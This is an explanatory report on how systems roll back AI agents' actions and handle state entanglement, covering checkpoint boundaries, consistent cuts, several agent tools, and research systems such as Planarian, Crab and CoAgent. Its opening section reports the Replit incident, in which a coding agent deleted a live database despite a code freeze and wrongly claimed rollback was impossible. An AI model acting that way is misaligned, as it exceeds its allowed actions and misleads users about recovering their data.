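# State entanglement when the actions of AI agents are rolled back

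## What a rollback restores and what it leaves unchanged

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model only produces text. Software called the harness reads that text, carries out any requests in it, such as editing a file or changing a database record, and adds the results to the model's next input. The harness repeats this process, so an agent can write programs, update customer records and send email for hours with little supervision. Some of what it does will be wrong, and someone will want to undo it.

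A rollback returns some part of a system's state to an earlier moment. Database engineers have used rollbacks for decades, and many agent products now include them in some form. They are harder to use well with agents, because agents' actions soon mix with other work. For example, a colleague edits a record that the agent changed, a second agent acts on the new value, and an email goes out. By the time a user asks for the rollback, the state she wants to undo and the state she wants to keep depend on each other, so undoing one leaves the other lost, stale or inconsistent. This dependence is called state entanglement. Systems can handle it in broadly four ways: restore everything to one moment, reverse only the agent's own actions, keep changes separate until somebody accepts them, or keep a permanent record that every restart must stay consistent with.

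Many enterprises seem to need rollback. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of how agents recover, cites an enterprise survey from the same year in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures.

The best-known case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a company whose customers build apps by describing them to a model. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a code freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback would not work, but he later wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, that "the rollback did work". Accounts of the recovery differ a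 little. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, while Replit's spokesperson credited the company's checkpoints, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*. The spokesperson also said that the agent had "hallucinated" that a rollback was impossible, and that Replit now makes the agent search the company's documentation for accurate information. Whether a rollback is possible depends on the software around the model, and the model's text is weak evidence of it. A user who believed the agent might have given up data that could still be recovered.

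### Where an agent's state lives

An agent's state is spread over more places than a user normally sees. One is the context, the text that the model receives at each step: instructions, conversation, past tool calls and their results. Another is agent memory, information kept after a context ends, such as notes on a project or on a user's preferences, which the harness feeds back to the model later. State also exists in the files in the workspace, the folder where the agent works, and in running processes. A test server, for instance, may hold data in its working memory that no file contains.

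Remote services also hold some of the state, such as a mailbox, a payment processor, or a customer database on another company's machines. Other people and agents work independently in many of the same places, usually without knowing that a rollback might happen. One request to "update the price list" can leave traces in nearly all of these stores, and no single program controls them all.

### Checkpoints and their boundaries

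A checkpoint is a saved copy of chosen parts of the state at one moment. The choice of parts sets the recovery boundary, which separates the state that a rollback restores from the state that it leaves unchanged. A change outside this boundary, such as a sent message or a completed payment, is an external effect.

A rollback can restore a checkpoint or reverse actions one at a time. Reversing actions works well when each has an exact inverse, such as deleting a file that the agent created. Many actions have no inverse and allow only a compensating action, which counteracts the original. A refund compensates for a payment, but both transactions stay on the bank statement. For an email, the best available compensation is a second email with a correction. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" feature for agents, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation's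 control are harder to undo.

When a checkpoint covers several parts, they also have to be consistent with each other. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that patches a vulnerable file, tests the patched version and notes in its conversation state that the tests passed. A recovery then restores the conversation from after the test but the file from before the patch. Both copies are genuine, but they never existed at the same time, and the agent may then submit the vulnerable file as tested.

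A consistent cut rules this out. It is a set of saved states in which no part reflects an event whose cause is missing from another part. Wu and colleagues define it formally, building on Chandy and Lamport's classic work on distributed systems. Let $C_K$ be a checkpoint that covers the set of parts $K$, let $H(C_K)$ be the set of all events that its saved states reflect, and let $e_a \prec e_b$ mean that event $e_a$ causally precedes event $e_b$. The checkpoint is consistent if, whenever $H(C_K)$ contains an event $e_b$, it also contains every event $e_a \prec e_b$ that belongs to a covered part.

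The copies in a consistent cut can be taken at different times. A database copy from 10:02 and a folder copy from 10:05 form a consistent cut as long as nothing in the folder depends on what happened to the database in those three minutes. The definition applies only to the parts the checkpoint covers, so a checkpoint can meet it even if everything outside the checkpoint is inconsistent with the restored state.

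### An invented example

This report uses the following invented case throughout. A company keeps its customer records in a database that an agent can access.

- 09:59: the system saves a checkpoint.
- 10:00: the agent raises the discount on 40 customer records from 5% to 15%, writes a local report and emails the sales team.
- 10:20: a colleague corrects three phone numbers in those records and sets a fourth record's discount to 20%.
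- 10:30: a second agent reads the 15% discount from the database and sends ten quotes at that rate.
- 10:45: the user notices that the discount was a mistake and rolls back to 09:59.

Suppose the rollback covers only the customer database and the folder with the report. All 40 records go back to 5% and the report disappears, as the user intended.

The rollback also erases the colleague's work. The three phone numbers are wrong again, and the customer with the negotiated 20% is back at 5%. Nobody asked for these changes, and unless someone compares the versions, they may go unnoticed until a call fails to go through.

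The agent's context is now stale. It still holds the tool results from 10:00, which show 40 records at 15% and a completed report, although the rollback undid both changes. If the user asks the agent to add five more customers to "the same promotion", it may well give those five 15% and leave the 40 at 5%.

Restoring the database does not change what is outside the boundary. The email is still in the sales team's inboxes, and ten customers still have quotes at 15%.

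Finally, the parts contradict each other. The database shows 5%, the quotes show 15%, and the second agent's log shows that it read 15% from a database that no longer has any record of it. By the definition above, this is an effect without its cause. An auditor who looked only at the database would conclude that the second agent made the number up.

The colleague lost her edits because the rollback boundary included too much, while the stale memory and the quotes survived because it included too little. Widening the boundary to cover the agent's memory and the second agent's log would remove some of the contradictions but also erase more work that somebody wanted to keep. Much of the disagreement among the four approaches is about how to avoid this tradeoff or which side of it to accept.

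### The restored system as a mixture

Wu and colleagues put the general situation into one expression. In slightly shortened notation, a system that rolls back at time $t_r$ carries on from the state

$$X = (C_K \oplus \rho,\; W^{t_r})$$

Wu and colleagues call these parts "processes", meaning anything in the agent system that changes independently: the main agent, a subagent (a helper agent that the main one starts), the conversation state, the workspace files. $K$ is again the set of covered parts, or the recovery boundary. $C_K$ is the checkpoint, which holds one saved state for each part in $K$. For a part $j$ outside $K$, $\rho_j$ is whatever state that part is in after the recovery, and $\rho$ is the collection of these states. $\oplus$ combines the restored and uncovered parts into one internal state. $W^{t_r}$ is the outside world, which stays as it was at the moment of the rollback.

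In the discount example, $K$ contains the customer records and the local folder, both in their 09:59 state. The customer records are in a remote database, which would normally belong to $W$, but here the rollback tool can reach it. The agent's context and memory are the $\rho_j$, still in their 10:45 state. The inboxes, the ten quotes and the second agent's log belong to $W$ and are also in their 10:45 state.

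A part of the system that the checkpoint doesn't cover can end up in a newer or older state than the checkpoint. It may be newer because it kept running, as the agent's memory did here, which Wu and colleagues call newer-state carryover. It may be older because it crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which they call older-state fallback. In their example, an agent checks a deployment manifest, a file that specifies what is to go live, and records it as validated. The harness saves that record in the checkpoint, but the manifest sits in a temporary workspace outside it. After a crash, the workspace is restored from its original template and the validation record from the checkpoint, so the agent may deploy a manifest that was never checked.

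A checkpoint of every internal part, with $K$ equal to the full set of processes, would remove the $\rho_j$. It would leave $W^{t_r}$ unchanged, and the outside world can change without any action by the agent. Wu and colleagues describe a checkpoint that includes a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents. After one of them leaves the company, a rollback restores the old list, and the next document goes to the former employee.

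The expression describes the mixture a rollback produces, but not whether that mixture is harmful. Many are harmless. A cached web page from 10:45 next to source code from 09:59, for instance, may never matter. Wu and colleagues test for harm using what they call execution continuity, which holds if the security-relevant states, decisions and effects that survive the recovery could all belong to one valid run without a rollback. A system can fail this test because of what it contains, such as the file that counts as validated although nobody validated it, or because of what it does next. If a rollback takes an agent back to just before a payment, with the one-time approval intact, the approval can authorise the same payment twice.

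### What current tools restore

Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems that checkpoint agents and found three kinds of recovery boundary. Some systems save framework state, which is the harness's record of messages, progress and pending steps. Others save the workspace files. A third group saves a whole operating environment, including its disk, working memory and running programs. The table lists what seven products restore, according to their makers' current documentation. Replit is not one of the five products that Wu and colleagues describe in detail, and it does not fit into any one of the three kinds.

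| Tool | What goes back | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Graph state of one thread: messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Files, long-term memory stores, remote services |
| CrewAI | Configuration, agent memory, task progress, outputs | Files, remote services |
| Cline | All project files, or the conversation, or both | Running processes, remote services |
| Hermes | Files that the agent wrote, and the last conversation turn | Files with later hand-edits, earlier turns, running processes, remote services |
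| Claude Code | Files changed with the editing tools, or the conversation, or both | Most changes by shell commands and subagents, remote services |
| E2B | A whole sandbox: disk, memory, running processes | Everything outside the sandbox |
| Replit | Files, development database, the agent's memory | Production database, outside services |

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents an agent's work as a graph of steps and saves a checkpoint after each round. Returning to a checkpoint does not undo the agent's effects on the outside world. LangChain warns that the steps after the checkpoint run again, including their model calls and API requests (requests to other software), and may give different results. In the discount example, a LangGraph agent sent back to 09:59 would have a context from before the change, but the customer database would still contain the change, and the agent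 would probably email the sales team a second time. Long-term memory is stored outside the graph state, so it would also remain as it was at 10:45.

CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, includes agent memory in its checkpoints, and on a restore it skips the tasks that had already finished. Its documentation lists what a restore does not bring back, including guardrails that a developer wrote as program functions. These guardrails do not run after a restore unless the developer attaches them again, so a resumed run can lack a safety check that the original run had. CrewAI issues a warning when it writes a checkpoint that omits such guardrails.

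With the file-based tools, the user can often choose which parts to restore. Cline is a coding agent that works inside a code editor. After every file edit or command, it saves all project files to a "shadow" repository of Git, the standard version-control program, separate from the project's own history. Cline's *Checkpoints* feature lets the user restore the files, restore the task (which deletes the later messages and leaves the files alone), or restore both. Restoring only the files is recommended when code broke something, so that the agent keeps the discussion and can try another approach. The retained discussion resembles the stale memory in the discount example, but here it is partly useful.

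Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, has changed since Wu and colleagues described it. In their account, a rollback restores the files from the selected checkpoint and removes the most recent conversation turn. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* now describes a default that protects later edits. Each time Hermes writes a file, it stores a fingerprint of the contents. On a rollback, it skips any file that no longer matches its fingerprint and lists the skipped files for the user. Hermes still does the old full restore if the user adds `--all` or if it has no fingerprints on record. The protection applies to whole files. If the 40 customer records were one file, the colleague's edits at 10:20 would make Hermes skip it, and she would keep both her phone numbers and the mistaken 15%. Checkpoints are also now off by default, and a rollback removes at most one conversation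 turn, however far back it restores the files.

Anthropic offers file checkpointing for its Claude models in Claude Code, its coding agent, and in the Agent SDK, a library for building other agents. In Claude Code, the user can restore the code, the conversation or both to the point of any earlier prompt that still has a checkpoint. The Agent SDK restores only files and does not rewind the conversation. Both track files that the agent changes with its editing tools, but they generally miss changes made with shell commands and the edits of most subagents. They usually miss the user's manual edits too, unless those edits are to a file that the session has also edited. A rewind returns such a file to its earlier contents, so it would presumably also remove a colleague's later correction to that file.

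E2B rents out sandboxes, isolated computers in the cloud where agents can run programs. Its snapshot captures disk and memory, and a rollback starts a new sandbox from the snapshot while the original keeps running separately. This boundary is the widest in the table and best keeps the parts inside it consistent with one another. But it covers only the sandbox, so if the harness runs on another machine, the agent's context may stay at 10:45 while the sandbox returns to 09:59. E2B also has a snapshot for pausing a sandbox that saves only the disk. When the sandbox resumes, its files are as they were, but every program has to start afresh, which is older-state fallback by design.

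Replit has changed what a rollback restores more than once. Around the time of Lemkin's loss, its documentation included a warning, quoted by The Stack, that a rollback removed edits "by you or the AI-powered features" along with database changes and conversation context. In a later version of the documentation, restoring the database was optional and off by default. According to Replit's current guidance, a rollback restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory together, and a dialog lists them before the user confirms.

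Checkpoint rollback now leaves the production database, which real customers use, unchanged. Someone who lost live data as Lemkin did would need a separate point-in-time restore, which by default reaches back seven days. After one restore, the user can restore again to an earlier moment but not to a later one. Restoring the database does not change the app's code. To return code and production data to the same moment, the user has to restore the database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. The result is a consistent cut only if the user chooses two moments that match.

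## The case for restoring everything to one moment

Someone who restores code with one tool and a database with another has to find saved versions of the two that match. The most direct way to avoid this is to save everything together as one version and restore only whole versions. On this view, rollbacks leave contradictions because separate tools save and restore the parts, and handling each part more carefully will not help.

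*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for restoring everything to one moment. It describes an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If a rollback reverts only the report, the report no longer matches the database. The paper therefore argues that the saved version itself should guarantee consistency, so that users, harnesses and agents don't each have to arrange it.

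### What goes wrong when parts return separately

A program running on a single machine keeps open files, loaded libraries and assumptions about installed packages in its memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that rolling back only the files leaves the program working with contents that are no longer on disk. If only the program is rolled back, the files will have changed in ways its memory does not reflect.

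In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Safe to Resume?*, measured how the amount of state restored after a crash affects whether an agent's task still comes out right. They recorded tasks that agents had solved in a clean run, then replayed the recordings with one crash at a random point. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands, restoring only the conversation gave a correct result in 13% of runs with Claude Code and 8% with another agent, iFlow-cli. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28% and 42%. When Crab also restored the running processes, every run came out right.

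The gap depends on the task. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software projects and are graded only on the final patch, restoring the conversation and the files was enough in every run.

Replay also prevents the agent from noticing and repairing problems, so Wu, Chang and colleagues ran 50 Terminal-Bench tasks with a live model too. With only the conversation restored, the live agent solved 28% of the tasks, compared with 6% in replay. With the files restored as well, it solved 34%, compared with 48% in replay. The researchers suggest that the agent notices missing state and tries to correct it in ways that disrupt the run further. These experiments concern crashes, but a deliberate rollback that restores the same parts should leave the same state missing.

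Designers disagree about what "everything" includes. DeltaBox restores files and process memory. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the workspace files and the agent's context, but not processes. It saves a checkpoint of both at each decision the model makes, and a rewind returns both to the same checkpoint. On 82 long engineering tasks, agents with this system succeeded more often than agents that carried on from the broken state or started again with notes on earlier attempts. AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. Planarian restores some remote data, but it does not restore the agent's context. None of these designs restores files, processes, context and remote data together.

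### How Planarian saves and restores a version

Guo and colleagues call a saved version a statepoint. It covers the files and processes in the agent's sandbox and the remote data the agent has changed. It also includes a description of that state and of how earlier attempts that started from it turned out, which helps a user or an agent choose where to return.

The agent's local tools have to run in the sandbox, because the sandbox's boundary determines which files and processes belong to the version. Calls to remote services go through a proxy, a program between the harness and the service. The harness reaches these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for offering tools to agents. The proxy replaces the service's own MCP server, so the agent can make the same requests as before.

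To create a statepoint, Planarian goes through these steps:

1. It waits for commands and remote calls in flight to finish, and holds back new ones.
2. It freezes every process in the sandbox.
3. It saves the processes and the file system.
4. It notes the current position in the proxy's log of remote calls.
5. It unfreezes the processes and commits the statepoint, but only if every part succeeded. Otherwise the statepoint stays marked as pending, and Planarian does not treat it as valid.

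Without the wait, a database update could take effect after Planarian saved the files but before it read the log position. The freeze prevents the same problem locally, where a program might otherwise write to a file after Planarian saved the program's memory.

Planarian copies nothing from the remote service, so it can work with services that offer no checkpoints. The remote part of a statepoint is only a position in a list of the agent's own calls, and a rollback reverses the calls after that position.

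To roll back, Planarian first stops the sandbox so that no local program can act on half-restored state. The proxy then runs a compensating action for each remote call made after the restore point, starting with the latest. Next, Planarian restores the file system, and then the processes. When a program resumes, the files and the remote data should match its memory again.

Planarian can also fork a statepoint by starting a second sandbox from the same local state, so that an agent can try two alternatives side by side. If both branches wrote to one database, they would interfere with each other, so Planarian cuts the new branch off from the proxy unless the service can branch its own data, as the databases Neon and Dolt can.

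### Making a database update reversible

An SQL statement that sets 40 discounts to 15% does not contain the old discounts, so nobody could reverse it from the statement alone. Planarian's proxy runs a statement before the update to copy the old values of the affected rows, which Guo and colleagues call the pre-image, and another after the update to record the keys that identify the affected rows. To reverse the update, the proxy writes the old values back to rows the agent changed or deleted, and uses the recorded keys to find and delete rows the agent added.

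The original statement and the two additions run in a single transaction, so the database carries out either all three or none. An update therefore cannot go through without the record the proxy needs to undo it.

The order of the compensating actions matters when the agent has changed the same value twice. Suppose it raises a discount from 5% to 15% and then lowers it to 10%. Reversing the later change first restores 15%, and reversing the earlier one then restores 5%. In the opposite order, the discount would end up at 15%.

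In general, let $W_0$ be the state of the service at the snapshot, let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the agent's later changes, and let $c_i$ be the compensating action for $a_i$, so that $c_i(a_i(W)) = W$ for any state $W$ in which the agent made the change. The rollback then gives

$$c_1(c_2(\cdots c_n(a_n(\cdots a_2(a_1(W_0))))))= W_0,$$

because each compensating action cancels the change directly inside it.

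One change without a $c_i$ would break this chain. No statepoint from before that change could then be restored in full, even if all the other changes were reversible. If the proxy cannot make a request reversible, it therefore rejects the request before it reaches the service. This protects the guarantee but limits what the agent can do.

### Planarian's results

Guo and colleagues tested Planarian on games, system administration, software configuration and databases. In the table, "full snapshots" means a version of Planarian that exports all processes and file changes each time, using the standard function of Podman, the underlying sandbox software.

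| Test | Compared with | Result for Planarian |
|---|---|---|
| Three games, 100 steps each | No snapshots | 15 times the score in Mario, 1.4 times in Flappy Bird and in Minecraft |
| Tree search on nine system-administration tasks | Full snapshots | Snapshots 10 times faster; full snapshots made the whole run 9% slower |
| Nine system-administration tasks, snapshot after every tool call | No snapshots | 1% more time (full snapshots: 20%) |
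| 16 build and configuration tasks | No snapshots | Under 3% more time (full snapshots: 59%) |
| 50 database tasks, with rollback of sandbox and database | No snapshots | 3% more time |

The factor of 15 comes from one game. When the character in Mario died, the agent could look through its statepoints and try again from a good position, while the agent without snapshots had to start over. Taking snapshots can also change the timing of a game, so Guo and colleagues ran a control that took snapshots but never rolled back. It scored better than the agent without snapshots and worse than full Planarian, so part of the gain did not come from rollback. For the Minecraft test, they added hazards such as lava to a simplified simulator. These scores are evidence that retrying from a saved position helps, but they provide little evidence about consistency between local and remote data.

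The tree search explores several possible sequences of actions and returns to the promising ones, so it constantly needs snapshots and forks. Planarian's tenfold advantage shrank to 9% of the total time because most of the work, even for full snapshots, happened while the system was waiting for the model.

Only the database tasks used the whole design. Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's requests to a PostgreSQL database and replayed them with a snapshot after each request. The extra SQL statements made each database call take 1.3 times as long, but they added less than 0.3% to the total time. The rest of the 3% overhead came from the rollbacks and from requests in quick succession, which left no waiting time in which to take the snapshots. The experiment is good evidence that coordinated snapshots add little time, but weaker evidence that the restored data are correct, because it did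 not count how many restores came out right.

### Making frequent checkpoints cheap

A rollback loses everything since the last checkpoint, so people who want to restore whole versions need to save them often. Copying all memory and files at each step can cost more than it saves. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, Wu, Chang and colleagues found that a full checkpoint after every turn slowed Claude Code by a factor of 3.78, which was worse than starting each crashed task from scratch. (A turn is one exchange between the model and its tools.)

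Crab, their alternative, skips checkpoints that would save nothing new. Many turns only read files or list folders, but you can't tell this from the name of a tool call, because the same shell command can print a line or start a server. Crab therefore monitors the operating system for changes that last, and ignores temporary files and programs that have already ended. On Terminal-Bench, 87% of Claude Code's turns needed no checkpoint, 5% needed one of files only, and 8% needed one of both files and processes. The researchers also labelled 2,063 turns from iFlow-cli by hand and found that Crab had missed no change to files or processes. It sometimes reported a file change that had not lasted, but this results only in an unnecessary checkpoint.

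Crab makes the remaining checkpoints while the agent waits for the model. If the model answers first, Crab holds the answer back until the checkpoint is complete. Even with one crash per task, runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without crashes or checkpoints.

One of Crab's versions may combine files from a recent turn with processes from several turns earlier, if the processes have not changed in between. This is still a consistent cut, because the older copy omits no event that the newer one depends on.

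DeltaBox reduces the work of each checkpoint by not copying data that hasn't changed. In the tree searches that Dong and colleagues examined, an average step changed about 12% of process memory and 0.005% of the files, so most of a full copy would repeat the previous one. DeltaBox stores files in layers. At a checkpoint, it makes the current layer read-only and adds an empty one on top for new changes. A rollback switches back to the earlier stack of layers. For memory, DeltaBox keeps a frozen duplicate of the agent's process and starts a new process from it on a rollback. The duplicate and the original share all memory that neither has changed.

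A checkpoint in DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds on average and overlapped with the wait for the model, while a restore took 1.86 milliseconds. E2B took about 1.07 seconds to checkpoint and 0.42 seconds to restore. Managing state took 1–2% of the total time with DeltaBox, compared with 39–51% with the other systems tested.

Agents could also use fast restores to clean up after themselves. Wu, Chang and colleagues describe an agent that spent about three minutes trying to stop a virtual machine that was blocking a network port. They estimate from the recorded run that replacing each clean-up attempt with a one-second restore would have shortened the whole task from 434 to 307 seconds.

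Neither system restores state outside the sandbox, and DeltaBox also leaves out files inside the sandbox that are not in the task's repository. Dong and colleagues note that remote database writes need other methods, such as compensating actions or transactions on the service's side.

### When other people use the same service

Planarian can freeze its own sandbox but not somebody else's server, so its guarantee depends on what Guo and colleagues call isolation by tenant. A tenant is one user or customer of a shared service, and they assume that no other tenant changes the data the agent can read or write. A test database reserved for one agent meets this condition, but a personal calendar may not if its owner edits it by hand while the agent is working.

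The equation above shows what happens when the assumption fails. If the agent makes the change $a_1$ and a colleague then makes a change $b$, the rollback gives $c_1(b(a_1(W_0)))$. If $b$ affected only rows that the agent had not changed, the result is $b(W_0)$. Her work survives, which is a good outcome, although the state differs from the snapshot. If $b$ changed values that the proxy had saved in its pre-image, $c_1$ overwrites her values with the old ones. Her edit never passed through the proxy, so the proxy's log contains no sign of the conflict.

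A second limit is that the only remote operations the prototype can reverse are SQL operations on a database. The rules for reversing a request are specific to each MCP server, so someone has to write new ones for each additional service. *Safe to Resume?* reviewed twelve systems and found no general mechanism that ties arbitrary outside effects to a checkpoint. Planarian does this for one kind of effect and blocks the requests it cannot reverse.

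In the discount example, Planarian would repair the agent's own changes well. Rolling back to a 09:59 statepoint would return the discounts to 5% and remove the local report, and both would always match the same moment. The agent would still remember the promotion, but the harness would add a note about the rollback to its context.

The colleague would probably lose her work. Guo and colleagues describe a pre-image that contains the original values of the rows. If the proxy writes whole rows back, the three wrong phone numbers return. The proxy could instead write back only the discount column. That would keep the corrected phone numbers, but the customer with the negotiated 20% discount would still drop to 5%.

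The prototype's proxy has no way to reverse the email to the sales team, so it would not let the email out. The user would have nothing to correct at 10:45, but the agent also could not tell the sales team about the discount on an ordinary day, when the discount was right. Guo and colleagues switch on the sandbox's network access when a task needs it. An agent with that access could presumably bypass the proxy by sending the email with a shell command, and the rollback would then leave the email in the inboxes.

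The ten quotes would also remain, because the second agent sent them from outside the sandbox.

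## The case for reversing only the agent's own actions

In the discount example, restoring the customer database to 09:59 erases the colleague's edits along with the agent's mistake. One response is that a rollback in a shared system should aim for the state that would exist now if the agent had not acted but everyone else had, instead of an earlier one. In the example, that state would have 39 records at 5%, one at 20%, and three correct phone numbers.

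The database was never in this state, so no checkpoint contains it. A system has to compute this state from the present one and a record of what the agent did.

### Sagas and selective undo

Database researchers faced a related problem in the 1980s. A database normally keeps other users away from a transaction's data until the transaction finishes, so one that runs for hours can hold up many short ones. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other users' transactions can run between the steps. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that completed.

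Other users can see and build on each step as soon as it completes, so a compensating transaction can't simply restore the old data. Suppose a step books a seat on a flight that already has 80 passengers. Its compensation has to lower the current count by one, because writing back 80 would erase every booking made since. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) describes a range of correct compensations, from traditional undo to special-purpose actions that depend on the application.

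A saga compensates for a process that stopped partway, but the user in the discount example wants to undo one finished action and keep the later ones. This is called selective undo. Thomas Berlage described a version for graphical interfaces in 1994. Designers of collaborative editors have also built it, because an author may want to undo her own change after a co-author has typed something else.

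Edwards and Petricek (2025) include selective undo in Baseline, an experimental system that stores data together with the history of operations that produced it. Undoing an operation should give what "would have happened" without it, if all the later operations had still taken place. Deleting the operation from the history is not enough, because later operations may depend on it and collaborators may already have copies that include it. Baseline instead computes a new operation to apply to the present state:

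1. It works out the inverse of the past operation. If the operation deleted an item from a list, the inverse puts the item back in its place and restores its contents.
2. It adjusts this inverse for the operations that followed.

For example, suppose an agent changes a task's "person responsible" field from Jack to Jill. A colleague then turns that field into a list so that several people can share a task. The original inverse, "write Jack in this field", no longer fits, so the adjusted inverse replaces "Jill" with "Jack" in the list.

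If the colleague had replaced Jill with somebody else, the adjusted inverse would do nothing, because Baseline gives later writes priority over an undo. By the same rule, the customer with the negotiated 20% would keep it.

### When the order of operations matters

A bank balance shows why the adjustment is necessary. The balance starts at 100 and an agent adds 20 by mistake. A colleague then either adds 5 or multiplies the balance by 1.1.

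| | Colleague adds 5 | Colleague multiplies by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance after both changes | 125 | 132 |
| After restoring the checkpoint | 100 | 100 |
| After subtracting the agent's 20 | 105 | 112 |
| If the agent had never acted | 105 | 110 |

Restoring the checkpoint loses the colleague's change, whether she added 5 or multiplied by 1.1. Subtracting 20 gives the right answer if she added, but leaves 2 too much if she multiplied, because her multiplication also turned the 20 the agent had added into 22.

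In the notation used for Planarian, with $a$ for the agent's action, $b$ for the colleague's later one and $c$ for the inverse of $a$, the target is $b(W_0)$, but applying the inverse now gives $c(b(a(W_0)))$. If the order of $b$ and $c$ makes no difference, then

$$c(b(a(W_0))) = b(c(a(W_0))) = b(W_0),$$

and the plain inverse is correct. Otherwise the system needs an adjusted inverse $c'$ for which $c'(b(a(W_0))) = b(W_0)$. In the multiplication case, $c'$ subtracts 22. Baseline has no operations for adding or multiplying, but its adjustments serve the same purpose.

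To find $c'$, a system has to know what the colleague did, not only the result. If the log records "set balance to 132", the number could be 120 times 1.1, or it could come from a bank statement and have nothing to do with the agent. Baseline gives priority to later writes, so it would leave the balance at 132. This protects the colleague's work but may preserve the agent's error in it. Agents can easily produce such writes too, because they can read a value, calculate a new one in the model and write only the result.

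Baseline can make its adjustments because it records every operation as it happens. A tool that watches an ordinary database from outside may not be able to do this. Even so, Edwards and Petricek call Baseline's rules "worryingly complex and still incomplete". They also say there is no objective test of whether an adjustment preserves what the user meant.

Even a complete log would not settle every case. The colleague may have offered 20% because she saw 15% in the record and wanted to improve on it. Without the agent's mistake, she might have offered 10%. Selective undo repeats her operation as she made it, but it cannot determine what she would have decided without the mistake, so someone would have to ask her.

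### Letting affected agents reconsider

If another agent made the later change, the system can prompt that agent to reconsider. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea in a system for agents working on the same live services at the same time.

They show the problem with two agents on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines. Each program's settings name an image, the packaged version to run. A faulty update has left three services on a bad image, and agent A has to find and repair all three. Agent B has to prepare a canary for one of them, geo. A canary is a trial copy that will later receive a small share of real traffic, and this one should use the same image as geo.

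Agent A lists the services before the canary exists. Agent B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one, and builds the canary from it. Agent A then repairs the three services on its list. Its final check shows the canary, but Agent A judges the canary to be outside its task. Both agents report success, and the canary stays on the bad image, ready to receive real traffic at the next release.

If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up on the good image. Agent B made its mistake because it relied on a reading that went out of date. The agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each its own objects to change would not have prevented the error.

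CoAgent is a software layer between the agents and the services. Agents may act on shared state only through registered tools, and each tool declares what it reads and writes. A tool that changes something has three parts. "Prepare" saves whatever a reversal will need, such as a copy of a database that the tool is about to delete. "Execute" makes the change, and "reverse" returns the object to its state before the change.

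On its own, the reverse part could erase later changes just as a checkpoint can. CoAgent avoids this by putting the agents in a fixed order when they start. The final result has to match what they would have produced by running one after another in that order. CoAgent enforces this in four ways:

- An agent sees the changes of agents before it in the order, but not of agents after it. Where possible, CoAgent answers such a read from a saved copy. Otherwise it temporarily reverses the later agents' changes.
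- Changes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent's change arrives late, CoAgent reverses the later agents' changes to the same object, starting with the last, makes the late change, and reapplies the others. It can skip this if a later agent has already overwritten the value outright.
- If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's context. That agent decides whether its plan is affected and repairs only the parts that are.
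- A tool with no possible reversal, such as one that sends email, has to wait until all earlier agents have committed, meaning that their changes are final.

The same unwinding would solve the balance problem. Starting from 132, the system would reverse the multiplication to get 120, reverse the agent's addition to get 100, and repeat the multiplication to get 110.

Notices go only from earlier to later agents, because two agents could otherwise correct each other forever. Suppose one agent sets $x$ to half of $y$ while another sets $y$ to half of $x$. Every write makes the other agent's reading out of date and triggers another correction. With a fixed order, the earlier agent writes once, and the later one corrects its own result and stops.

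In the canary case, CoAgent notifies agent B when agent A repairs geo. Agent B rereads the image, sees that only the canary's image depends on it, and changes that one setting. The repair is complete 6.4 seconds after agent A's change.

### CoAgent compared with other methods

Lyu and colleagues compared CoAgent with two standard database methods. With locking, an agent reserves everything it reads or changes until it finishes, and other agents have to wait. With abort-and-retry, agents work freely, but an agent has to start again if another one changes something it has read.

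In the canary case, running the agents one after another took 50.2 seconds. Locking took 53.1 seconds, because each agent was waiting for the other and agent B had to restart. Abort-and-retry took 63.7 seconds and threw away about 32 seconds of agent B's work. CoAgent took 32.8 seconds, one second more than the uncoordinated run that left the canary on the bad image.

The full test had ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials of each pair under each method. A trial counted as correct if its result matched that of running the two agents one after the other, in either order. The table gives speed and cost relative to this sequential running. Cost means the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes.

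| Method | Correct results | Speed | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% of trials | About 1.5 times | About the same |
| Locking | Far more than without coordination | 1.04 times | Substantially higher |
| Abort-and-retry | Far more than without coordination | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent | About 5% below one after the other | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Locking and abort-and-retry work badly for agents because agents read widely before they act. A database transaction may touch a few rows for a few milliseconds, but an agent may list a whole cluster and then work for minutes. Per trial, locking led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks, in which each agent waited for the other, and abort-and-retry led to an average of 0.95 restarts.

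Lyu and colleagues designed these pairs to conflict. Five of the original tasks came from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, a set of repair tasks on a live cluster. Tasks in these collections never compete for the same objects, so the researchers wrote a second agent by hand for each task to cause a known type of conflict. The 13% measures how damaging such conflicts are, but not how often they occur in ordinary work.

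CoAgent guarantees a correct result only if the agents follow its mechanical rules, including using only registered tools, and correctly judge what a notice means for their plans. The formal proof also assumes that each agent would succeed if it ran alone. The software can largely enforce the rules, but the model has to make the judgement itself. In five of the 100 CoAgent trials, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

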